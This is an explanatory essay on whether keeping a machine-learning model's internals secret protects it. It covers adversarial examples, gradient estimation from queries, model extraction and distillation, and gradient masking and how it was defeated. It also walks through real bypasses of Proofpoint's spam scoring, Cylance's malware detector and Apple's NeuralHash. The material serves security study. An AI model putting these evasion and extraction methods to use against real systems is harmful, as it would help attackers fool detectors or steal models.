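# Black-Box Machine Learning and Secrecy: Whether Hiding a Model's Internals Protects It

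## What can be hidden about a model, and what an attacker can see

In black-box machine learning, the owner of a trained model lets people use it through an interface but keeps its internals private. A user submits a photograph, a loan application or a question and gets back a label, a score or a passage of text. The numbers the model uses to compute that output stay on the owner's servers. Lenders, fraud-detection services and several of the companies that build the largest language models work this way. According to *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), owners keep models private because good ones are expensive to make and because revealing them raises security and privacy concerns.

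People disagree about how much hiding a model's internals protects it, and the phrase "black box" confuses the debate because it has two meanings. It can mean that the owner deliberately withholds the internals from people who could otherwise inspect them (secrecy), or that the internals are hard to understand even for someone who has them (inscrutability). People often use an argument about one to settle a question about the other.

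### The parts of a model

Jagielski and colleagues use the word "model" to mean an architecture plus parameters. The architecture is the design, which covers the kind of model, the number of layers and the operation each layer performs. The parameters, most of which are called weights, are numbers that training adjusts a little at a time until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples, the training data. The trained model runs without this data but may retain traces of it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *SoK* that models have enough capacity to memorise parts of their training data.

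The owner of a language model might also want to hide its system prompt and its reasoning trace. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the owner places ahead of whatever the user types. The reasoning trace is the intermediate text that many current models write before their final answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that this intermediate text can reveal capabilities and risks that the final outputs do not.

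An owner can release or withhold each of these separately. A company can publish its weights and say almost nothing about its training data, or publish its system prompt and keep its weights private. So it makes little sense to ask whether a model is secret without saying which part. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to a model from information about it, and counts the training data and system prompt as information.

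### From input to output in a very small network

Take a toy network that receives two numbers between 0 and 1, say the brightness of two pixels, and sorts pictures into cars, trucks and carrots. It has one hidden layer with two neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero (an operation known as ReLU):

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 3x_1 - x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ -x_1 + 4x_2)$$

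The output layer then combines the two hidden values into one score per label:

$$z_{car} = 2h_1 - h_2 \qquad z_{truck} = -h_1 + 3h_2 \qquad z_{carrot} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

That makes ten weights in all. Feed in the picture (0.6, 0.4) and the hidden values come out as 1.4 and 1.0, and the scores as 1.8 for car, 1.6 for truck and −0.6 for carrot. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

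$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The result is 52% car, 43% truck and 5% carrot. The label is whichever probability is largest, so the network's answer is "car".

Large networks do the same thing in more steps. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes a classifier as a chain of layers, each feeding the next, with softmax at the end. A language model also ends with softmax, but its labels are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. It computes a logit for every possible next token, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a sampling rule picks one token. The model then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

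Each step towards the final answer discards information, but some discard much more than others. Converting logits to probabilities loses only the logits' overall level, since adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Anyone who sees the exact probabilities can still work out the gap between any two logits. For example, the gap between the car and truck logits is the logarithm of 52/43, or about 0.2. Reducing the probabilities to a label discards nearly all the information, since the network returns "car" both for a picture it scores at 52% car and for one it scores at 99.9%.

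### What the attacker is after

Computer security traditionally sorts attacks by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and Papernot and colleagues carried that scheme over to machine learning, with privacy added. The US standards institute NIST has its own version in Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, who file the theft of a model under privacy, next to the exposure of its training data. For judging secrecy it is better to pull those two apart, because an attacker who wants a patient's record may have no use for the weights. That leaves three goals: to fool the model, to copy it, or to learn private facts from it. (Attacks on availability, which slow or disable a service, have less to do with what the owner hides.)

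Fooling a model usually starts with a gradient, which lists how fast the result of a calculation changes as each number that goes into it rises. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to work out how to adjust them. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. In the toy network, car leads truck by 0.2, and near this picture the lead is 13x₁ − 19x₂, so its gradient is (13, −19). Lowering the first pixel by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.01 reduces the lead by 0.32, which changes the label to "truck". The picture is now (0.59, 0.41), and a person could not tell it from the original.

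An adversarial example is an input changed, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Carlini and Wagner distinguish targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do. They also stress that "slightly" needs a measure, such as the number of pixels altered, the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, or the largest change to any single pixel.

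Researchers were at first puzzled that such small changes are enough. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why using only a linear model, which multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results. If there are n inputs, the weights have average size m, and an attacker shifts every input by ε in the harmful direction, the output moves by εmn, which grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. Suppose a photograph has 150,000 pixel values and the weights have an average size of 0.01. A shift of 0.007 per value, the amount Goodfellow and colleagues used to fool an image classifier called GoogLeNet, would move the output by 10.5. Their fast gradient sign method applies the same reasoning to networks that are not linear. It computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input, then moves each input by ε in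 whichever direction raises the error. With larger shifts of 0.25 on images of handwritten digits, the method raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

Jagielski and colleagues rank copies of a model by how closely they match the original. The strictest is an exact copy, with every weight identical, which they show queries alone cannot produce for ReLU networks. The toy network shows why. If we double the weights going into the first hidden neuron and halve the weights coming out of it, every output stays the same for every picture, so no series of queries could tell the two sets of weights apart. The best an outsider can hope for is a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output as the original on all inputs. A high-fidelity copy is less demanding, since it only has to agree with the original, mistakes included, on the inputs the attacker cares about. The least demanding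 is a copy that is about as accurate as the original but makes its own mistakes.

Jagielski and colleagues call all of these extraction. A narrower definition is clearer, so here model extraction means recovering a hidden model's parameters, or its exact function, from its answers to queries. Distillation means acquiring a model's abilities by training on its outputs, and most of it is innocent. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to work in 2006 on compressing a large collection of models into one small model. The name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to transfer what a cumbersome model had learned to a smaller one that was easier to deploy, and they saw that much of this knowledge was in the probabilities the model gave to wrong answers, which a label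 leaves out. For example, a model may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it gives to a carrot.

Hinton and colleagues raise the small probabilities by dividing the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Logits of 10, 5 and 0 normally give probabilities of 99.3%, 0.7% and almost nothing. At a temperature of 5 they give 67%, 24% and 9%, which makes it easier for a second model to learn how the less likely classes rank. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities at a raised temperature. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the examples used to train the small network. After they corrected one parameter,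 it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

Hinton's group owned both models. An outsider who receives full probabilities can still soften them by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling so they sum to one. An outsider who receives only labels or text can train on those too, but learns less from each answer.

An attacker may instead want private information. Vassilev and colleagues list membership inference (finding out whether a given record was in the training data), data reconstruction (recovering the records themselves), and property inference (learning facts about the data as a whole). For language models, they add the extraction of training text and of the system prompt.

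Attackers often copy a model as a step toward another attack. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish thieves, who want the model for its value, from attackers on reconnaissance, who want a copy to study. An attacker can compute any gradient in the copy, which is called a substitute model, and use it to build an attack. If the attack also works on the hidden original, it is said to transfer. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner assumed that their attacker had the complete network, partly because earlier researchers had shown that an attacker without access to it could use a substitute.

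### Levels of access

What an attacker can work out depends on what comes back from a query, and on what else the attacker knows.

| Level | What the attacker gets | What the attacker can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Label only (the hard-label setting) | The chosen label; from a language model, the text | Which side of a boundary an input falls on and, with many queries, roughly where the boundary runs; examples to train another model on |
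| Probabilities | A probability for each label or token | The gaps between logits; estimates of the gradient; softened targets for distillation |
| Logits | The raw scores | All of the above, plus the common level that softmax discards |
| Partial access (grey-box) | Queries plus some internal information, such as the architecture or some hidden values | A substitute model of the same design; attacks guided by whatever the owner has revealed |
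| Full access (white-box) | Architecture and weights | Every internal value and exact gradients; further training; a perfect copy |

In the toy network, an attacker learns much more from probabilities than from labels. An outsider who knows none of the ten weights sends in (0.6, 0.4) and finds from the probabilities that car leads truck by 0.2. The outsider then sends (0.61, 0.4), and the lead is 0.33. The lead rose by 0.13 for a nudge of 0.01, so the first entry of the gradient is 13. One more query gives the second entry, −19. With labels only, all three queries return "car" and the outsider learns almost nothing. With this method, a photograph with 150,000 pixel values would take about 150,000 nudges if the attacker changed each value separately.

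Someone with black-box, or query-only, access can send inputs and see outputs but nothing else. Whether probabilities count as ordinary outputs depends on convention. Vassilev and colleagues treat a classifier's confidence scores as part of what a query returns. A language model's ordinary output is text, so Charnock and colleagues class token probabilities and logits as grey-box access, and warn that they may reveal architectural details such as the width of the hidden layers. They class raw reasoning traces as black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) also uses "grey-box" for a business that runs someone else's model and has the logs and system prompts but cannot see the weights.

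An owner can also let outsiders run any computation on a model, including computing gradients and training it further, without letting them take a copy of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this de facto white-box access. It allows everything in the last row of the table except copying the model.

### Secret, or merely hard to understand

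The levels of access measure secrecy, so inscrutability needs a different scale. The usual starting point is Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article on spam filters, fraud detection, credit scoring and other systems that sort people and their affairs. Burrell separates three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, where the material is available but the reader lacks the skill to follow it. The third comes from the nature of machine learning and the scale at which it operates, and even skilled readers cannot overcome it.

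Disclosure ends secrecy, and training or a hired expert deals with technical illiteracy. Neither remedy does much about the opacity that comes from a model's scale, which is properly called "inscrutability". Technical illiteracy matters a good deal to a citizen refused a loan, but hardly at all when a capable attacker targets a model.

Set secrecy against inscrutability and there are four combinations, all of them in use.

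| | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Legible** | FICO's credit scorecards | The Public Safety Assessment |
| **Hard to understand** | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

A credit scorecard adds up points, giving more for a long record of on-time payments and fewer for a recent default. FICO, whose scores many US lenders use, publishes the broad categories but keeps the exact points secret. A loan officer could follow the table if FICO released it. The Public Safety Assessment, which some US courts consult when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, is also a points table, but its nine factors and their weights are public.

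Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025, is closed-weight, meaning outsiders can reach it only through an interface. Even the two outside bodies that tested it before release had less than a week with it, according to Charnock and colleagues. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its language model Kimi K3.1 Pro online for anyone to download, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights. Nobody can fully explain why that model answers as it does, even though anyone with enough hardware can compute every value inside it.

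So a model's secrecy and its difficulty to understand vary independently, and they change for different reasons. A leak could make FICO's scorecards public in an afternoon. Moonshot's release made Kimi's weights public but no easier to understand. The distinction matters for attackers because they can compute a gradient if they have the weights, even if they don't understand them. Finding (13, −19) took only arithmetic, and software does the same arithmetic on far larger networks.

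People who accept all of this still disagree about the value of secrecy. Some apply Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography and argue that a designer should assume the attacker already knows the model. Defenders of concealment reply that it is a useful layer of defense even when imperfect, because it makes attacks slower and more expensive. Auditors and outside researchers object that a model hidden from attackers is usually also hidden from the people who check it.

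## The view that a hidden model should be treated as known

The principle comes from *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article on army ciphers by Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. The article lists six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could rely on for years. The second is that the system must not require secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that its users must be able to memorise the key and change it whenever they want.

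Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, codebooks and machines that an army needs to use a cipher. The French army of the day relied on codebooks, and if too many people held them, the enemy might capture one in any battle. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard had already stolen the cipher of a French commander, Suchet, and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that the army could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries were free to copy.

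Modern cryptography relies on keeping only the key secret. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) defines the rule this way, treating everything else as public knowledge, and quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version, "the enemy knows the system". A key is a random number, often 256 bits long, so an owner whose key leaks can generate another in an instant, and the cipher is as strong as before. If the safety of messages depended on a secret design, a leak would force the owner to invent a new cipher and distribute it to everyone who used the old one.

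In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) applied the idea to computers and called it "open design". They wanted protection to depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design, and never on an attacker's ignorance. Many reviewers can then look for flaws without weakening the system, and a sceptical user can check it before trusting it. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

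This reasoning applies fairly directly to machine learning. A model can leak because engineers and cloud providers handle its weights, and some companies install it on millions of customers' devices. An owner who tests a model only against attackers who know nothing about it does not know how it will hold up after a leak. Testing against an attacker who knows everything also covers attackers who know nothing. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore told researchers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works, even when the attacker can only send queries. Gorelik (2019), in *Is security through obscurity back?*, argued that attackers will keep trying whether or not a model is transparent, and that hiding it makes their attempts harder to defend against.

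### Weights make a poor key

Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, observe that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget the clause about changing the key. That clause is hard to apply to machine learning. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot learn anything about it by sending queries. Random numbers drawn afresh each time the model runs meet both conditions. A fixed random number added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker who knows roughly what the output should have been can find the number by subtraction.

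A model's weights fail both tests. Replacing them means training the model again, which takes a lot of money and time for a large model. The new model may also share many of the old one's mistakes, since it learned the same task from much the same data. The weights also shape every answer the model gives. Someone can collect any number of messages encrypted with a good cipher and learn nothing useful about the key, but in the toy network, three queries that returned probabilities were enough to work out the gradient.

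So the weights are more like Kerckhoffs's codebooks than his keys. They are bulky and slow to replace, and they contain the working method. This strengthens the case for assuming a leak, since a leak would do lasting damage.

The comparison with cryptography also shows a weakness in the argument. A cryptographer can publish everything except the key because some ciphers stay secure when only the key is secret. People who build image classifiers have no such design, so the advice not to rely on secrecy, though sound, leaves them without an alternative.

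The principle also does not apply equally to everything an attacker might want. A designer can sensibly ask whether a model would still resist being fooled, or still keep its training data private, if the attacker had the weights. But the question makes no sense when the worry is that someone will steal the weights, because it assumes they already have. In that case the weights are closer to the message than to the key. The owner can encrypt them on disk but has to decrypt them to run the model.

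### Gradient masking

A defence can also hide only the model's gradient. Gradient masking removes or degrades the gradient that an attacker would follow to find inputs that fool the model, but the same inputs still fool it.

Suppose the owner of the toy network rounds both pixel values to two decimal places before they reach the first layer. An attacker who has the weights and knows about the rounding tries the fast gradient sign method on the picture (0.6, 0.4). Without the rounding, the gradient of car's lead over truck was (13, −19). Now the software returns (0, 0), because the rounding removes any tiny change to a pixel before it can affect the output. With a gradient of zero, the method doesn't change the picture. Anyone who tested the defence this way would think it had worked.

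But (0.59, 0.41) already has two decimal places, so rounding doesn't change it and the network still labels it "truck". The attacker can no longer tell which way to change the input, but a wrong answer is exactly as close as before.

It is easy to get the directions back. The rounded picture is almost identical to the original, so the attacker can apply the rounding when computing the output and ignore it when computing the gradient. If f is the classifier, g is the rounding step and x̂ is the picture, the attacker uses

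$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary gradient at the rounded picture, (13, −19). An outsider without the weights could also find it by sending queries with larger nudges. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 still moves the lead from 0.2 to 0.33, as it did before the owner added the rounding. That outsider would do better than an attacker who had every weight but trusted the zero gradients the software reports.

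Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list it as a warning sign when an outsider's attacks work better than an attack with full access to the model. An attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can, so the full-access attack is probably broken. Another sign is that an attack still fails when there is no limit on how much it can change the picture, since unlimited changes can fool any classifier.

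They used the rounding-step trick on defences that made gradients wrong or nonexistent. When defences added random changes, so that every run produced a different gradient, they averaged the gradients over many runs. Other defences passed the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. For these, they rewrote the problem in terms of another variable whose gradient did neither.

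Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of all nine had argued that their defences held against an attacker with full access, though none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues' name for gradient masking that a defence's design makes inevitable. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely, reducing four of them to 0% accuracy, and broke the seventh partially.

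The better result of the other two came from adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. It kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 95% for an ordinary network that isn't under attack. Adversarial training therefore gave real protection, but much less than several of the masked defences had appeared to.

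None of the nine designers relied on keeping the model secret. The seven defences that masked their gradients had looked strong because they defeated attacks that follow the gradient, and because their designers had not tested them thoroughly enough to see that attacks adapted to the defence would succeed. A year later, Carlini and colleagues called tests with unadapted attacks necessary but of very limited use, and saw no reason to study an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in an earlier paper to show that some defences failed even against it. They now regretted not making that purpose clear, and asked others to stop citing the paper to justify such tests.

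This advice is several years old and has become standard teaching. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) formally defines the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Researchers who propose a defence today are expected to attack it themselves, using methods designed to defeat it. This is harder with the largest closed language models, because many outside testers can only send queries, so they cannot run a full-access attack.

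Like gradient masking, keeping the weights private denies an attacker the exact gradient without removing the inputs that fool the model. How much protection this gives depends on how well the attacker can find those inputs using queries or a substitute model.

### Three hidden models that came out

Proofpoint sells email filtering to businesses. One of its spam engines used a private model to give each message scores, which the product wrote into the email's header, the block of technical details that travels with a message. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, released code that used collected scores to train a copycat model. Despite the title, this was distillation, which gave them a substitute to study without recovering Proofpoint's parameters.

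In March 2020 the problem was added to a public catalogue of software flaws. According to the entry, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could learn enough from the copy to write malicious emails that scored well.

Proofpoint disputed how much this mattered. Its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10. The company said that the copied score was an intermediate figure that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. It added that its newer engine changed in real time and separately for each recipient, so this kind of bulk copying would not work on it. Customers could also remove the scores from their headers without affecting the filtering.

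Proofpoint was in effect claiming that it could replace its secret quickly, which is Kerckhoffs's third requirement. The argument is reasonable, although the company published no test of the newer engine with it. Leaving the scores in the headers is harder to defend. If the filter worked just as well without them, including them gave outsiders free training data for no benefit.

Cylance, an antivirus maker owned by BlackBerry, had a harder problem because its model ran on customers' own computers. The company encrypted the model and made the surrounding code difficult to read. In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the security firm Skylight Cyber describes how it worked out the scoring anyway, with help from patent filings, public talks and the product's detailed logs. The encryption was little obstacle because the product had to be able to decrypt its own model.

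Skylight found that the model gave a lot of weight to text inside a file, and that text from one popular game counted strongly in a file's favour. Adding some of that text to malware got all of the top ten samples for May 2019 past the detector, along with close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and announced a fix three days after Skylight's disclosure. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features counted for too much, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center gave the reported success rate as about 85% and Cylance's own figure as 50%, and judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. It expected the patch to make similar attacks harder to find, but thought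 the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave enough room for tampering.

In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that SE Labs, an independent tester, had tried the original technique and some others on the updated product, which caught every variation. This is good evidence that the update stops the attacks SE Labs tried, but it can't rule out attacks nobody had thought of, which was CERT's concern. The day after BlackBerry's announcement, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

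Apple's NeuralHash was also stored on devices that Apple did not control. It is a neural network that turns a photograph into a short code, so that resized or compressed copies should get the same code. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash on iPhones to look for known images of child sexual abuse. Later that month, a developer using the name AsuharietYgvar found a version already in iOS 14.3, under disguised names, and rebuilt it to run on an ordinary computer. In *AppleNeuralHash2ONNX*, iHorseHead posted the announcement to a MacRumors forum.

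*NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) reports that within hours someone had claimed a collision, meaning two different images with the same code. In *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, Schneier (2021) expected the next step to be harmless images that the system would flag as prohibited, and complained that Apple had never seemed to consider how people would attack the system as a whole. Apple replied that the reverse-engineered version was not final, and AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* reported that the company would not use it. Apple dropped the scanning plan in December 2022, after a much wider dispute about privacy.

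Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* disagreed with Schneier and found the episode unsurprising and not very important. Both reactions are compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. If the rest of a system is safe with the model exposed, recovering the model should change little, but Schneier doubted that Apple had built it that way.

These cases support the view most strongly for models installed on other people's machines, since Saltzer and Schroeder had that kind of wide distribution in mind. They are weaker evidence about a model that stays on its owner's servers. Proofpoint's scores revealed enough to build an imitation, but nobody in the three cases took exact weights from a server. The sample is also skewed, because people rarely publish failed attacks on hidden models.

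### Designing for a leak without causing one

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer must not depend on secrecy but may still use it. Petitcolas writes that the designer of a cipher should treat the method as public while creating it, but need not publish it. Saltzer and Schroeder conceded in a footnote that open design was not universally accepted, especially among people used to military security. Some of those people agreed that a mechanism shouldn't depend on ignorance but still wanted its design kept secret, because secrecy could make breaking in much harder and increase the risk of getting caught.

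Kerckhoffs rejected a similar argument. Some officers thought a cipher was good enough if it took the enemy three or four hours to break, since most battlefield orders were out of date by then. He answered that some messages stay important for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. A model that its owner rarely changes has the same problem, because a trick that works today will probably work next month. Delay helps an owner like Proofpoint more, if its filter does change faster than an attacker can copy it. An owner who has tested a model against an attacker with the weights can still keep the weights secret, so a real attacker must steal them or work without them.

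## The view that concealment is a useful layer of defence

People who favour concealment mostly accept that a hidden model has flaws and may one day leak, but they argue that hiding it makes attacks harder. An attacker who has the weights can search for inputs that fool the model on their own computer, for as long as they like, without the owner knowing. With access only to the interface, they must send every attempt to the owner, who can log it, charge for it and refuse the next one.

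An outsider who measures a model's gradient for one photograph by slightly changing one pixel value at a time needs about 150,000 queries. At a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand queries, one gradient would cost $150. An account that sent 150,000 nearly identical photographs would also look unusual in the logs. More efficient attacks need fewer queries, but software such as PRADA checks queries for signs of them.

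The owner also controls what the answers contain. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that changes what an outsider can learn about the gradient from a classifier's scores. The defence lowered the success of all four attacks tested without making the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs, but it made each answer take about 15% longer. Athalye and colleagues showed that defences that blurred the gradient did badly against attackers who had the weights. An outsider doesn't have the weights, so blurring is more useful here, though an attacker who works from a substitute model may not need the scores at all.

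Few people would rely on concealment alone. They would use it as part of "defence in depth", which means stacking several imperfect barriers so that an attacker has to get past all of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), AI developers are adopting this strategy, with safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring. Even so, sophisticated attackers got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, that chance would be about 7%, and an attacker cut off after three attempts would succeed only 19% of the time. The cut-off is imperfect because a real attacker can open a new account, and it is impossible if the attacker has the weights.

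After learning of an attack, the owner of a hosted model can fix the weakness for every user at once. In *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, Hadley (2026) notes that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what.

### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) turned these advantages into a general approach to releasing AI. The developer keeps the model on a server and answers queries, so people can use it without receiving the model file, which they could copy and inspect if it were published.

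Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what purpose. A developer can build some into the model, for example by training it so that it never learns a dangerous skill, and can enforce others by vetting users, setting quotas and blocking people who break the rules. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. Keeping the weights secret is one of these controls, and it supports the other protections by stopping people from removing them.

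Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an interface. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and considered the rest case by case. It could enforce these rules because it could see how people used the model through the interface, whereas anyone with their own copy could have ignored them.

Publishing only part of a model doesn't achieve the same thing. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't use the chatbot without that code, but those who found a replacement online could use it without restriction. Shevlane concluded that developers can't limit people to good uses of a model by choosing how much of it to disclose.

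The approach is much less effective for models on users' own devices, where Shevlane called it "an uphill struggle". Cylance and Apple had already discovered this. The approach also does not require total secrecy. For instance, an outside researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. *Beyond Release* (2025) likewise criticises the "open versus closed" debate as too narrow because it neglects how people get access to a system.

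One objection to structured access is that it gives a great deal of power to the companies that run the servers. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, whereas open release lets everyone use a model as they please but gives them no say in how others use it. That is a fair point about what "democratising" AI means, but it depends on someone creating those bodies, and until they exist the company decides. Keeping models closed also has drawbacks. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists greater transparency, wider testing and less market concentration among the benefits of open weights.

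### Weights cannot be recalled

A company that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot get them back once they are published. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can train a released model further to get around its safeguards. A developer who later finds that the model is dangerous can do very little about the copies other people have.

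Theft has the same result. RAND (2024), a research organisation that studied how to secure model weights, reported that leading language models of the day had leaked permanently at least once, and arguably twice, one from Meta and the other from the French company Mistral. RAND focused on weights because they contain the product of nearly all the expensive work. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would need only the architecture, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

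Fireworks AI revoked and replaced its login credentials after a breach this autumn, but it had no way to revoke the model weights that intruders had accessed. The US company, which stores models and data for its customers, said on 10 November that the intruders had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, according to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language news report.

Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, so a developer who is unsure how dangerous the model is has a good reason to wait. How much waiting achieves depends on how soon others release comparable models. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025, and Özcan and colleagues described the gap as closing rapidly. If the worry is a dangerous ability that open models will soon have too, withholding one company's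 weights may delay access to it by less than a year. Withholding achieves more if the worry is that company's own training data, which a rival's release doesn't expose.

### A secret asset and a hidden flaw

Kerckhoffs objected to systems that stop working once the enemy understands them. Even if a model doesn't have this weakness, its weights can be worth guarding because they were expensive to make or because people could misuse them.

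Cylance had both kinds of secret: an asset, which was its malware detector, and a flaw, which was that text from a popular game made malware look harmless. BlackBerry could issue an update when Skylight exposed the flaw, but no update would have recovered the investment if a competitor had copied the detector. It is therefore consistent to require that a design remain secure after publication and still keep the weights secret.

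Weights are also easier to keep secret than the architecture. As RAND explains, a leading model's weights fill terabytes, so copying them takes a large transfer that a company can watch for, and most staff never need to read the whole file. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many more people have to know it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that design know-how in general is hard to protect for similar reasons. It exists in code, documents and conversations, and outsiders can sometimes infer it from how a system behaves. The experts they consulted thought that even the least capable adversaries could readily obtain it through people, for example from an employee who says too much at a conference.

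The distinction between protecting an asset and hiding its flaws is harder to draw for neural networks, because the file of weights is the asset and also lets anyone who can compute a gradient find the flaws. A company may keep the weights secret to protect its investment and gradually come to rely on that secrecy to hide the flaws too.

### Designing around attacks

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies can make attacks rare or unprofitable without building a robust model, meaning one that adversarial examples don't easily fool. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one, and the robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

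They use a simple formula to compare the two. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy A, a fraction p of all inputs are attacks, and the robust model gives up z in accuracy. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model works, and that the robust model gets attacks wrong no more often than anything else. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − p)(1 − A) + p and the robust model's is 1 − A + z. If all errors cost the same, the two break even when

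$$z = pA$$

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even before counting the extra training it needs.

The result changes a lot if attacks do more damage than honest mistakes, and Raff and colleagues concede that they can. A borrower approved by mistake may still repay the loan, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If an error caused by an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the robust model's accuracy can fall to about 86% under the same calculation. The case against robustness is therefore strong only where attacks are rare and not especially costly.

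Secrecy helps to keep attacks on machine-learning models rare. Raff and colleagues class attacks with full access to a model as impractical against an average company, because the attacker would first have to break in, and an attacker who could alter a hospital's computers could simply change a patient's record instead of doctoring a scan. They also cite an earlier study, which Raff co-wrote, where attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full access. They acknowledge that their ratings of how likely each attack is are mostly their own judgement.

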